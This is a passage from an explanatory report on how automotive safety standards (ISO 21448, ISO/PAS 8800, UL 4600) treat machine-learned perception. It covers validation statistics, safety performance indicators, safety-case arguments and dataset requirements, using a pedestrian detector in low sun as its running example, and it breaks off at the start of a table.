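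Rating a missed pedestrian C0, because the driver can still brake, would end the assessment under ISO 21448 too. But that rating is harder to defend under ISO 21448, because the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. One of ISO's examples is a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free motorway assistant. Looking at a phone because the car brakes for pedestrians is similar. Low sun makes a C0 rating even harder to defend, because it can dazzle an attentive driver and the camera at the same time.

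### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a person crosses at noon and the detector finds them | Area 2: tests have shown that the detector misses people in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody considered a person carrying a surfboard, but the detector would find them | Area 3: nobody considered low sun reflected from a wet road, and the detector would miss the person |

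Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They change the system to move known scenarios from area 2 to area 1, and they search for area 3 scenarios so that they can deal with those too. Neither area has to be empty at release, but the remaining risk from both must be acceptable.

The standard groups the possible changes into modifying the system, restricting the function, handing control to a person and dealing with misuse. For the detector, engineers could choose a camera that copes better with strong contrast, collect more images in low sun or let the radar start gentle braking by itself. They could also restrict the function by switching pedestrian braking off when glare covers the image, but pedestrians would then lose the protection just when drivers see badly.

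### How much risk is acceptable?

An acceptance criterion states what level of risk counts as reasonable. ISO's examples include one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles from which a company can derive its criterion:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires a company to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
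- GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", compares the new system with the one it replaces.
- MEM, minimal endogenous mortality, limits the added risk to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate in any age group.
- Positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes.

Whether a component is acceptable can depend on which principle is applied. A detector that misses everyone in low sun could still have a positive risk balance, because it saves people at other times and doesn't interfere with the driver's own braking. The same detector would fail ALARP if a slightly more expensive camera solved the problem.

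A validation target is a value engineers use to argue that they have met the criterion. ISO gives the example of no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours. The definition does not set Y, so the developer has to work it out statistically.

### How many hours are enough?

Suppose that a hazardous event has an unknown probability *p* in each trial, and that *n* independent trials pass without one. The probability of such a clean record is

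(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, engineers set this expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true probability were higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. After 1,000 pedestrian encounters without a miss, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 3 in 1,000. For continuous driving, *T* hours without an event similarly give an upper bound of about 3/T events per hour.

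Inverting the rule shows how much driving a target requires. The table assumes 20 test cars, each driving eight hours every day at an average of 50 km/h.

| Target rate | Driving needed without an event | Time for 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 19 days |
| 1 in 1 million km | 3 million km, or 60,000 hours | 375 days |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | About 5,100 years |

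The top row is the BMW framework's example figure for a lane-keeping system that the driver can easily correct. Abbaspour and colleagues give one event per million kilometres as an example SOTIF target. The bottom row is ISO 26262's ceiling for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Test driving can therefore support a claim about an assistance system with an attentive driver, but it cannot by itself support the rates that engineers expect from critical hardware.

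These are also the minimum distances, because they assume that no hazardous event occurs. One event raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-a-million target then requires 4.7 million kilometres. A company that restarts its count after each event and reports only the final, event-free run has not met the target.

### How a clean record loses its value

The count of test kilometres applies only to the version of the system that drove them. If engineers retrain the detector on more images in low sun, its weights change and, strictly speaking, the new version has no test kilometres. It will probably do better in low sun, but it may miss people the old one detected. Engineers can replay recorded images through the new network, which is much cheaper than driving again. This is a fair test only if they did not use those recordings to find and fix the detector's mistakes, because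 the results would then overstate how well the network handles new images. A new camera, or a windscreen with different optical properties, can also make the old recordings unsuitable.

Different roads have a similar effect. Suppose the test fleet drove 60,000 hours without missing anyone and met a pedestrian in low sun once every 500 hours. The overall miss rate would then be below about one in 20,000 hours. But the fleet met only 120 pedestrians in low sun, so the detector could still miss up to 2.5% of pedestrians in those conditions (3/120). If the manufacturer sells the car in a northern city where such encounters are ten times as common, the same detector could miss a person every 2,000 hours.

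Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the acceptance criterion as a formula that includes this dependence:

Σ P(i) over inputs where A and G hold ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs where A holds ≥ AC

P(i) is how often input *i* occurs on the road. A is the set of assumptions about the surroundings, such as speed and weather, and G is the guarantee, such as detecting the pedestrian in time. AC is the required proportion. A test usually gives a simpler number, the share of test inputs the component got wrong, which counts every input equally. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe P(i) for something as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is always an approximation.

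Trials must also be independent. A hundred drives along one street at the same hour, with the same commuters at the same crossing, count as far fewer than a hundred independent trials.

### Reducing the driving through redundancy

Engineers can reduce the amount of test driving by testing the parts of a redundant system separately. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls reliance on test driving alone the "Approval Trap" and gives an example of a car with three different types of sensor, which brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their failures are independent, the estimated probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data. Showing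 with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than this would take about 270,000 successful stops, by the 3/n rule.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which is doubtful in low sun because strong sunlight can disturb laser sensors as well as cameras. If one encounter in 10,000 involved a condition that blinded two sensors at once, the vote would fail at least nine times as often as calculated. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. The framework assumes independence for a first analysis and treats dependent performance separately later.

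### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Critics can object that nobody can list unknown scenarios, so nobody can show that area 3 is small. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports the premise by describing roads and similar settings as "open worlds", where a system will meet new kinds of object even within the conditions it was designed for. Software that detects unfamiliar objects does not solve the problem, because a network learns only the features it needed in training. If a new object differs in some other way, the network may represent it as something familiar.

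Engineers can still put an upper limit on the total risk without a list. An endurance run samples unknown scenarios about as often as they occur, so a run without incidents puts an upper limit on the rate of incidents from known and unknown scenarios combined. Engineers can also estimate the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The method counts the kinds of scenario that have turned up exactly once. If 12 of 10,000 recorded encounters were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 12 in 10,000.

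This estimate depends on how finely engineers divide scenarios into kinds, and it does not show whether the unseen ones are dangerous. Engineers can fill part of that gap by systematically listing conditions, such as sun height, road surface, clothing and direction of movement, and testing combinations that a fleet would rarely meet. They will still miss any condition not on the list. The statistical reply is therefore convincing for unknown scenarios that occur fairly often, but weak for a large number of very rare ones.

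### Release and field monitoring

ISO 21448 provides for a review of the evidence that ends in a recommendation on whether to release the function. The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase, with topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving problems. Monitoring cars in operation also helps address unknown scenarios, because customers' cars cover far more kilometres than any test fleet.

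Monitoring emergency braking systems works much better for detecting unnecessary braking than for detecting missed pedestrians. A driver whose car brakes for no reason notices and may complain, as hundreds did to the French authorities. A missed pedestrian usually leaves no trace, because the driver brakes or the person steps back, and the detector recorded an empty road. A manufacturer could look for these cases by having the car store images whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has reported nothing. Otherwise, the manufacturer may learn only from accidents that the detector misses pedestrians in low sun.

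### Annex D.2 on machine learning

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning in its introduction and lists functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms among the causes of hazards that it covers. Its guidance on machine learning is in Annex D.2, part of an informative annex of about 20 pages that also covers topics such as communication between vehicles and their surroundings.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonizes the concepts in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448 with those in an annex to ISO/TS 5083. It also adds specific guidance on defining safety requirements for machine learning, analysing its safety and producing evidence during development and deployment. A developer working from ISO 21448 alone would know to address a learned detector's functional insufficiencies, but would have much less help turning that into requirements and evidence. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision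 since 14 October 2025.

### The causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimize performance. Hazard analysis is still done under the vehicle-level standards, so work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins once engineers have assigned safety requirements to the AI system.

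The document adds a causal model that traces an error back into the development process. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025) illustrates it with an animal on the road. The data specification omitted that type of animal, so the training set contains none, the network does not recognize it, and the car may hit it. The animal's presence is the triggering condition, but the root cause is the earlier omission from the specification.

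In 2022, Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, should refer to a causal model. In Burton's version, a root cause creates an insufficiency in the network, and certain inputs turn that insufficiency into a wrong output. The output leads to an unsafe action only if later processing fails to catch it. Engineers can therefore remove the cause before release or intercept the error while the car is driving. Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector.

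| Error | Weakness in the network | Root cause | Measure before release | Measure while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Does not generalize to new cases | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Missed pedestrian | Not robust | Small changes in the image affect the output | Training on deliberately altered images | Robustness certificates |
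| False alarm | Does not generalize to new cases | Conditions on the road differ from the training data | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar images |

The remedy depends on the root cause. Skoglund and colleagues explain that the cause may lie in the AI safety requirements, the dataset or the design of the model. If the training set contained too few images taken in low sun, engineers should collect more. If glare has erased the person from the image, more such images will not help, and the car needs a different sensor.

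### Deriving AI safety requirements

A machine-learned component will fail some tests even when the requirement is precise, as in the BMW framework's example of detecting a pedestrian within 50 metres and locating them to within 1 metre along the road. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore provides a method for deriving requirements that allow for uncertainty.

Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this for the component that decides whether the car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed.

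| Starting point | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle-level requirement | Use diverse sensors to confirm that the car is on a permitted road |
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres |
| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Even performance | Keep accuracy within 2% across urban, suburban and rural areas and on wet and dry roads |
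| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, request a safe state within 100 milliseconds |
| Known weaknesses | Check the calibration of the sensors every ten minutes |
| Measures outside the car | Update the map at least every 24 hours |

They describe the list as a proof of concept, and some of its numbers do not fit together. The component calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road that often, it produces 180,000 results in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of those to be wrong, but the same requirement allows only one. The two figures are compatible only if "false classification" means something other than a single wrong result, such as an error that lasts several seconds.

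The limit on false classifications is also not fully linked to the risk target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, while the example target is one undesired event per million kilometres. Something else, such as the driver noticing the wrong road, has to stop 999 out of 1,000 errors from becoming undesired events. Abbaspour and colleagues would measure the remaining risk in tests and, if it is too high, tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

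A threshold of this kind is useful only if the confidence values match how often detections are correct. Burton says that about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct, which neural networks do not achieve automatically. The choice of threshold also trades the two braking hazards against each other, because a system that accepts pedestrian detections at lower confidence will miss fewer people in low sun but brake for more shadows. Burton therefore describes safety assurance as an optimization between conflicting goals.

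To handle low sun, engineers could add the sun's height and direction to the definition of permitted inputs. They could then limit how far the detection rate may fall below its midday value, and require the car to rely more on radar when glare covers a set fraction of the image. Each AI safety requirement must also connect to requirements for the data, which have their own lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800.

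### The assurance argument

The developer combines the evidence in an assurance argument for the AI system, and this argument contributes to the safety case for the whole function. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on such arguments, including the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative reasoning.

Burton describes four categories of evidence, which would look roughly like this for low sun:

- Direct measurement gives the share of pedestrians missed in a representative sample of encounters.
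- Tests of particular weaknesses show, for instance, how much glare the detector tolerates before it loses a person.
- Evidence on measures while driving gives the proportion of the detector's misses that the radar catches.
- Evidence on design includes the reasons for choosing this network and this training data.

No single category of evidence is normally enough. A low miss rate is more convincing if engineers also understand which conditions cause the misses, because they can then judge whether the test included enough of those conditions. Burton calls the remaining step from the evidence to the claim a "leap of faith", which the evidence should make as small as possible.

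The quantitative and qualitative parts depend on each other. After 3,000 encounters without a miss, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one miss in 1,000, but only reasoning can show that the encounters were independent and resembled the roads where customers will drive. ISO's August 2024 draft includes examples of "assurance claim points", which increase confidence in a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. For the detector, one such point would be the accuracy of the labels. People labelling images taken in low sun may overlook the same pedestrian as the network, and the test would then count a miss as a success.

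### Re-evaluation during operation

ISO/PAS 8800 includes a section on continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument after release. Training data reflect the conditions in which engineers collected them, and Skoglund and colleagues conclude that monitoring in service must check whether the assumptions made during training still hold. For the detector, new kinds of vehicle or clothing could undermine the argument even if the software stayed the same.

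If monitoring reveals an unacceptable risk, the manufacturer has to respond. A retrained model is validated and approved again before it goes into cars. This is consistent with the statistical point that a new model has no test record, but it leaves open how much of the evidence for the old model still counts. A manufacturer that updates its detector every three months cannot repeat a 375-day endurance run each time, so it has to argue from recorded data, simulation and an analysis of what changed.

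Sometimes retraining is not enough. Skoglund and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which, if the AI system cannot meet a requirement, engineers change the surrounding system, for example by adding a sensor or restricting the operating conditions. They may have to do this even if the detector performs well, because they cannot find enough suitable data to prove it.

### What the developer and the assessor have to decide

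ISO/PAS 8800 states in its introduction that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product characteristics" needed to reach an acceptably low risk. The developer therefore chooses the metrics, thresholds and tests, and must justify each choice for the project. The assessor has to judge whether the argument is convincing without a table like the one that assigns methods to each ASIL.

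The hardest choice is how to divide the vehicle's acceptable risk among its components, a step that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes has already been done. The BMW framework criticizes ISO 21448 as vague on this point for vehicles at Level 3 and above, and notes that it does no more than mention essential statistical methods such as stochastic simulation. Two manufacturers could therefore follow ISO 21448 carefully and accept different miss rates in low sun. An assessor could reject an argument with an obvious gap, but could not cite a clause that sets a maximum miss rate.

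Carmakers that put a language model into the vehicle have even less guidance. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines value alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values) and latency (the delay before a model responds). It finds the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment. A carmaker that buys its model from another company may also have no access to the model's internal workings, and would then need the provider's help to trace an error to its root cause.

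## What does UL 4600 ask a safety case to show about machine learning?

UL 4600 does not set a maximum miss rate for pedestrians either. UL says the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels, and that developers may choose their own technology and design process. They must produce a safety case that addresses a long list of topics. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that UL 4600 standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

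UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the pedestrian detector in this section is part of a driverless taxi. The taxi's developer cannot argue that an attentive driver will make up for the system's mistakes, because the scope text from UL (2023) excludes such arguments.

UL 4600 also treats risk differently from ISO 26262. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that carmakers usually assess and reduce the risk of each hazard separately. UL 4600 covers the total risk of the vehicle and its supporting services, and highly recommends adding up the individual risks. If each of 50 hazards causes a serious crash once in 100 million kilometres, each might look acceptable alone, but together they cause one every 2 million kilometres.

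The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), dated 17 March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed it as the most recent in June 2026. The first two editions appeared in April 2020 and March 2022. The third extended the standard to driverless lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Unlike the ISO standards, UL 4600 is free to read online after registration.

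### Clauses, prompts and grades

The core of UL 4600 consists of numbered clauses in chapters 5 to 17. Each clause has "prompt elements", which give more detail about what the safety case should address (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road.

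UL 4600 grades its prompts. Roughly speaking, a developer may not leave out a mandatory prompt, may leave out a required one only if it cannot apply to the vehicle, and must record a reason for leaving out a highly recommended one. Recommended prompts are optional advice. Some prompts are instead labeled "pitfall" to warn of a mistake that developers could easily make.

A developer can address a prompt about a driving condition by excluding that condition from the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a vehicle that does not operate in snow. Its safety case still has to cover unforecast snow that begins during a trip. The developer might argue that the vehicle can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the added risk to be acceptable.

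The taxi company could exclude low sun in the same way. It would then have to explain what the taxi does when the clouds part halfway through a journey, and what happens to the traffic behind if dozens of taxis stop at the same time.

### Self-assessment and independent assessment

UL 4600 requires two assessments. The development team first checks its own safety case, and an independent organisation then examines the case's form and technical substance. Koopman, who also wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explained in a blog post that the second edition gave the independent assessor a larger role.

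That organisation can belong to the same company if it is at arm's length from the developers. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body, but the standard does not require it. After the assessor signs off, Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room." A company receives no special certificate for conforming and does not have to announce it.

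### The provisions on machine learning

Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of UL 4600 cover sensing, perception and machine learning, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021). The review used the December 2019 voting draft, which is almost identical to the first edition. Other provisions that affect a learned component are spread throughout the standard. The last column of the table below applies them to the detector in the driverless taxi.

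| Provision | Subject | Evidence from the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Section 8.3 | Sensing | Measurements of the camera's image quality in glare, rain and darkness |
| Clause 8.4.1 | Acceptable performance of perception | At least the false negative and false positive rates |
| Section 8.5 | Machine learning | Reasons for the choice of network and training method, and results on altered and unfamiliar images |
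| Prompt 5.4.3.2 | Aspects of the vehicle that are difficult to reproduce | Measurements on the road of how often the detector misses people |
| Note 9.1.4.6.3 | Configuration management | A record of which version of the weights produced each road measurement |
| Clause 14.6.2 | Risks from software updates | An analysis of what retraining changed, and whether the road measurements need to change too |

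UL 4600 also covers errors and bias in training data and the qualification of software tools.

Clause 8.4.1 is unusual because it names specific metrics: the false negative rate, which is the share of real pedestrians that the detector misses, and false positives, which are detections of objects that are not there. Developers may add other relevant metrics, and for pedestrians they need to, because the false negative rate ignores where the missed people were. If the detector misses 100 of 10,000 people, the rate is 1% whether they were on a distant pavement or directly in front of the taxi. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, make the same criticism of precision, recall and the F1-score, the usual measures of detection accuracy, and propose a metric that takes safety into account. A useful safety case would therefore report misses by distance, speed and position in the taxi's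 path.

The evidence for section 8.5 is harder to define, because a learned component has no complete specification to test against. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the training data as capturing the functional requirements. It calls for tracing the data back to the system's requirements and forward into the trained component. For the detector, that might mean linking the requirement to detect wheelchair users to particular training images, and those images to test results for wheelchair users.

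Borg and colleagues wrote the safety case for SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system in their study, by following AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence. The safety case was large even though SMIRK runs only in a simulator and in a very limited set of conditions.

Borg and colleagues also found that simulated training data particularly limits the validity of negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A low false positive rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence that a taxi will not brake for shadows and statues in a real city. They warn that the formula used to choose between trained models involves essential trade-offs, such as between false alarms and missed people, so the safety case should explain how it weights them.

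### Safety performance indicators

A safety case records what its writers believed at the time, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check whether it still holds on the road. Each SPI is tied to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measured value with a threshold. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to act.

Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) explains why all three parts are necessary. A camera that misses 1% of objects may be good enough in a vehicle with other sensors but dangerous in one without them, so the miss rate means little until the safety case sets a threshold. Smooth cornering is desirable, but it is not an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

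UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators are meant to warn of harm before it happens, for example by counting the pedestrians that one sensor failed to detect.

A hypothetical leading indicator for the taxi's detector could test the claim that the camera misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in the taxi's path. The company can count the pedestrians whom the laser sensor detected and the camera did not, though this won't capture every miss because there is no driver to notice the others. If 100 taxis each meet 50 pedestrians a day in their path, the company collects 100,000 encounters in 20 days.

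The company would expect 100 misses in those encounters from a detector exactly at the claimed limit. A threshold of 80 is safer than one of 100, which such a detector would pass about half the time by chance. If misses are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about √100, or 10, so a detector at the limit would stay at or below 80 only about 2% of the time. A detector that misses 1 in 2,000 people would average 50 misses and almost never exceed 80.

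This SPI, like a clean test-driving record, can hide poor performance in low sun. If the camera misses 20 of 200 people in low sun and 40 people elsewhere, the total of 60 is still below the threshold, so the company needs a separate SPI for low sun. It also needs one for collisions and near misses, because comparing the sensors does not reveal people whom both the camera and the laser sensor missed.

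A collision SPI needs a different kind of threshold because collisions are so rare. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. If the taxi fleet has one after 10 million kilometres, that does not prove the safety case wrong, because a fleet that exactly meets the budget has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in that distance. The chance of two or more is only about 0.5%, so a second incident would be strong evidence against the claim.

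When an SPI crosses its threshold, the company should look for the root cause. Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses, including lower speeds, a smaller operating area, new training data and, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. They also identify ways the method can fail. A safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI, a claim can be false even though its SPI holds, and a warning may come too late to prevent a crash. They propose additional indicators to monitor the SPIs themselves, including one that would flag any loss that happened without a warning from the SPIs lower down in the safety case.

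### A small safety argument and how to attack it

In the slides for *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021*, Koopman divides the claim that a system avoids pedestrians into three smaller claims. The fragment below adapts them to the taxi and uses invented test results. It also includes a defeater, which is a reason a claim may be false.

- Claim: the taxi avoids pedestrians on the streets where it operates.
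- Sub-claim 1: the taxi detects pedestrians. Evidence: the detector missed 8 of 10,000 people in tests, and the limit was 10.
- Sub-claim 2: the taxi manoeuvres around the pedestrians it has detected. Evidence: simulations of busy streets.
- Sub-claim 3: the taxi stops if it cannot manoeuvre around them. Evidence: braking tests on a track.
- Defeater of sub-claim 1: the detector may not recognize a person who is lying on the road.

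The defeater resembles a real accident that Koopman and Widen describe. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck them too. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath.

An assessor could begin by asking how many of the 10,000 people in the tests were lying down. Suppose there were 12 and the detector missed 3. The overall result still meets the limit, but the detector missed a quarter of the people on the ground. With only 12 cases, the true miss rate for people lying down could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

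The assessor could then point out that the second and third sub-claims both depend on the first. A taxi that has not detected a person will not steer or stop for them, so the braking tests do not show that the taxi is safe for people the detector misses.

The top-level claim has a gap as well, because none of the sub-claims covers what the taxi does after hitting someone. A rule that the taxi stays put after any impact until someone has checked around and under it would address this better than collecting more images of people on the ground. The rule would work even if the detector failed to recognize the person who was hit, provided that the taxi reliably senses the impact, which would need separate evidence from the developer.

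### Can a convincing safety case be wrong?

Without the defeater, the taxi's safety argument looks complete, because each claim has evidence and the test result is within its limit. This illustrates the main criticism of safety cases, that a well-written argument can persuade readers without being sound. People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2009, a British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft and its crew of 14 found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, which undermined its safety case.

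The definitions in UL 4600 make this problem worse. The standard requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", but a reader can judge only the first two qualities from the text. Koopman and Widen also note that the standard defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, which lets whoever writes the case decide what "safe" means. A company could set a weak target and then argue convincingly that it had met that target.

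Koopman replies that SPIs exist because a safety case may contain gaps or false assumptions. Road data can contradict even a well-written argument. This is a good answer for frequent events such as missed detections, but a weaker one for rare accidents, where the first contrary evidence may be a death. The company also chooses the metrics and thresholds. The stronger independent assessment in the second edition helps more before release, because the assessor must look for technical errors as well as missing sections. However, the assessor can be an employee and the findings can stay private, which limits the assessment's value to the public.

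Another criticism is that hundreds of pages of prompts invite box-ticking. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people misunderstand the length of the document, and that "you only have to do the stuff that matters." The lists are meant to keep developers from missing something important. UL says the lists are not exhaustive and expects design teams to add to them. It calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

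The reply explains the purpose of the list convincingly, since a prompt about people lying on the road could have exposed the gap in the taxi's argument. But a developer could also answer such a prompt with one sentence and a dozen images. According to earlier work cited by Borg and colleagues, how to decide when a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently is an open question. The assessor therefore has to know enough about machine learning to recognize that a dozen images are too few.

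## What must be shown about training data and where it came from?

Developers need separate requirements for what the training data must contain, because a training set is not a specification. A dozen images of people lying on the road are too few, but even a thousand would be inadequate if they all came from one staged afternoon in a car park, or if the labellers had missed half the people. The automotive standards differ widely in how much they require of training data.

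| Document | Explicit demand | What an assessor would probably infer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Nothing specific to training data | Version control and change control, as for other inputs to safety-related software |
| ISO 21448 | No process for managing datasets | Data that covers known triggering conditions, such as low sun |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that considers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased training data | Figures on label errors and gaps, and records of how the data was collected |
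| ISO/PAS 8800 | A dataset lifecycle, a safety analysis of the data, and dataset requirements that trace to AI safety requirements | Named sources, trained labellers and a version history |

Salay and Czarnecki proposed three additions to close the gap in ISO 26262. Developers would have to collect a dataset for training, validation and testing, verify it against written dataset requirements, and quantify its uncertainty, including sensor noise and differences between the training and test data.

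The 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 called for data to be collected according to safety standards and with attention to "unintended bias or distortion". *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) points out that the document gave no specific recommendation on how to collect the data. The 2022 edition still lacks explicit support for dataset management, according to *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's account of a doctoral project.

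UL 4600 goes further. UL's scope text covers errors and bias in test data and field reports as well as in training data. It also covers engineering data management and defects in the equipment that collects and processes data, so a faulty recording camera in a test car belongs in the safety case. UL 4600 sets no limits of its own, so the developer must argue that the label errors in its data are acceptable.

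### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to specify, build and test a dataset much as they would software. Hawkins, whose road-sign example was published by BSI, the British standards body, lists the clause's requirements. The developer must define a dataset lifecycle that allows for repeated revision, identify the data properties that matter for safety, and analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate an AI safety requirement. The dataset requirements must then include countermeasures against those shortcomings.

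The clause names only four work products: the lifecycle, the dataset requirements specification, evidence of the safety analyses, and evidence of what each phase produced. Companies can organise the last as they like, so most document names in the table below are typical rather than prescribed. The errors in the table are examples for the pedestrian detector.

| Phase | Work | Typical document | Error it should catch |
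|---|---|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Ask how gaps or errors in the data could make the detector unsafe | Dataset safety analysis | Nobody considered people in low sun |
| Requirements | State what the data must contain and how accurate the labels must be | Dataset requirements specification | The detector must work at night, but no requirement calls for night images |
| Design | Choose sources, sensors, metadata and the split between training and test data | Collection and labelling plan | Frames from one drive end up in both the training and test sets |
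| Implementation | Collect, generate, clean and label the data | Dataset with collection and labelling records | Labellers overlook people half hidden by parked cars |
| Verification | Check the data against the requirements | Verification report | Some images have no labels |
| Validation | Check that the data suits its intended use | Validation report | The data meets every requirement, but the recording cameras sat higher than those in the product |
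| Maintenance | Monitor, correct and extend the data | Change log and new dataset version | Electric scooters have become common since the recordings |

Judging by the contents list of ISO's published text, safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's roughly fifteen pages, and maintenance less than one. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers repeat the analysis for the requirements, the design and the implementation, and add new requirements when they find a gap.

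One method is HAZOP, a hazard study that applies guide words to each part of a plan. For images of pedestrians at night, the guide word "no" means asking what happens if there are none, "less" if there are too few, and "wrong" if the labels are incorrect. Fault tree analysis instead starts with an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian in the dark, and traces it back to possible causes in the data. HAZOP is better at finding unexpected gaps but depends on which experts take part, while a fault tree can only explain hazards that somebody has already identified.

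ISO/PAS 8800 also lists data properties from which engineers can derive requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues name nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Temporality concerns the age of the data, and integrity concerns its protection against corruption.

Independence means that information does not leak from one dataset into another. If a developer splits successive video frames at random between training and test sets, the detector will be tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. Shared locations can also leak information. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which the training and test data often cover the same places. When the researchers separated the data by location, systems that draw maps from sensor data performed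 significantly worse.

Verification checks a dataset against its stated requirements, so it can miss problems those requirements don't cover. In an example by Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled. A set of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails, which reveals that 1,500 images skipped the labelling step. But 10,000 labelled images of one street at noon would pass. Validation should catch this problem because it considers the intended use.

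Another of their example requirements accepts only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden. This limit makes sense unless the detector has to find, for example, a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked van, in which case it removes images the detector needs. Reviewers can discover this problem only by following the link from the dataset requirement to the AI safety requirement, a link that Clause 11 requires.

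Rabe proposes to extend such links to individual images. Engineers would describe the operational design domain as a set of scenarios and assign each image to the scenarios it shows. They could then see which scenarios have no images or too few, and which images lie outside the domain. The method still has to be tested on large datasets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests a simpler method: tagging groups of unusual cases with the hazard they relate to and keeping those tags out of training.

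### The BSI example

Hawkins applies Clause 11 to a detector that must recognise road signs in the United Kingdom. The data consists of about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign. The developer sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. The dataset must meet five requirements.

| Requirement | Property | How the developer meets it |
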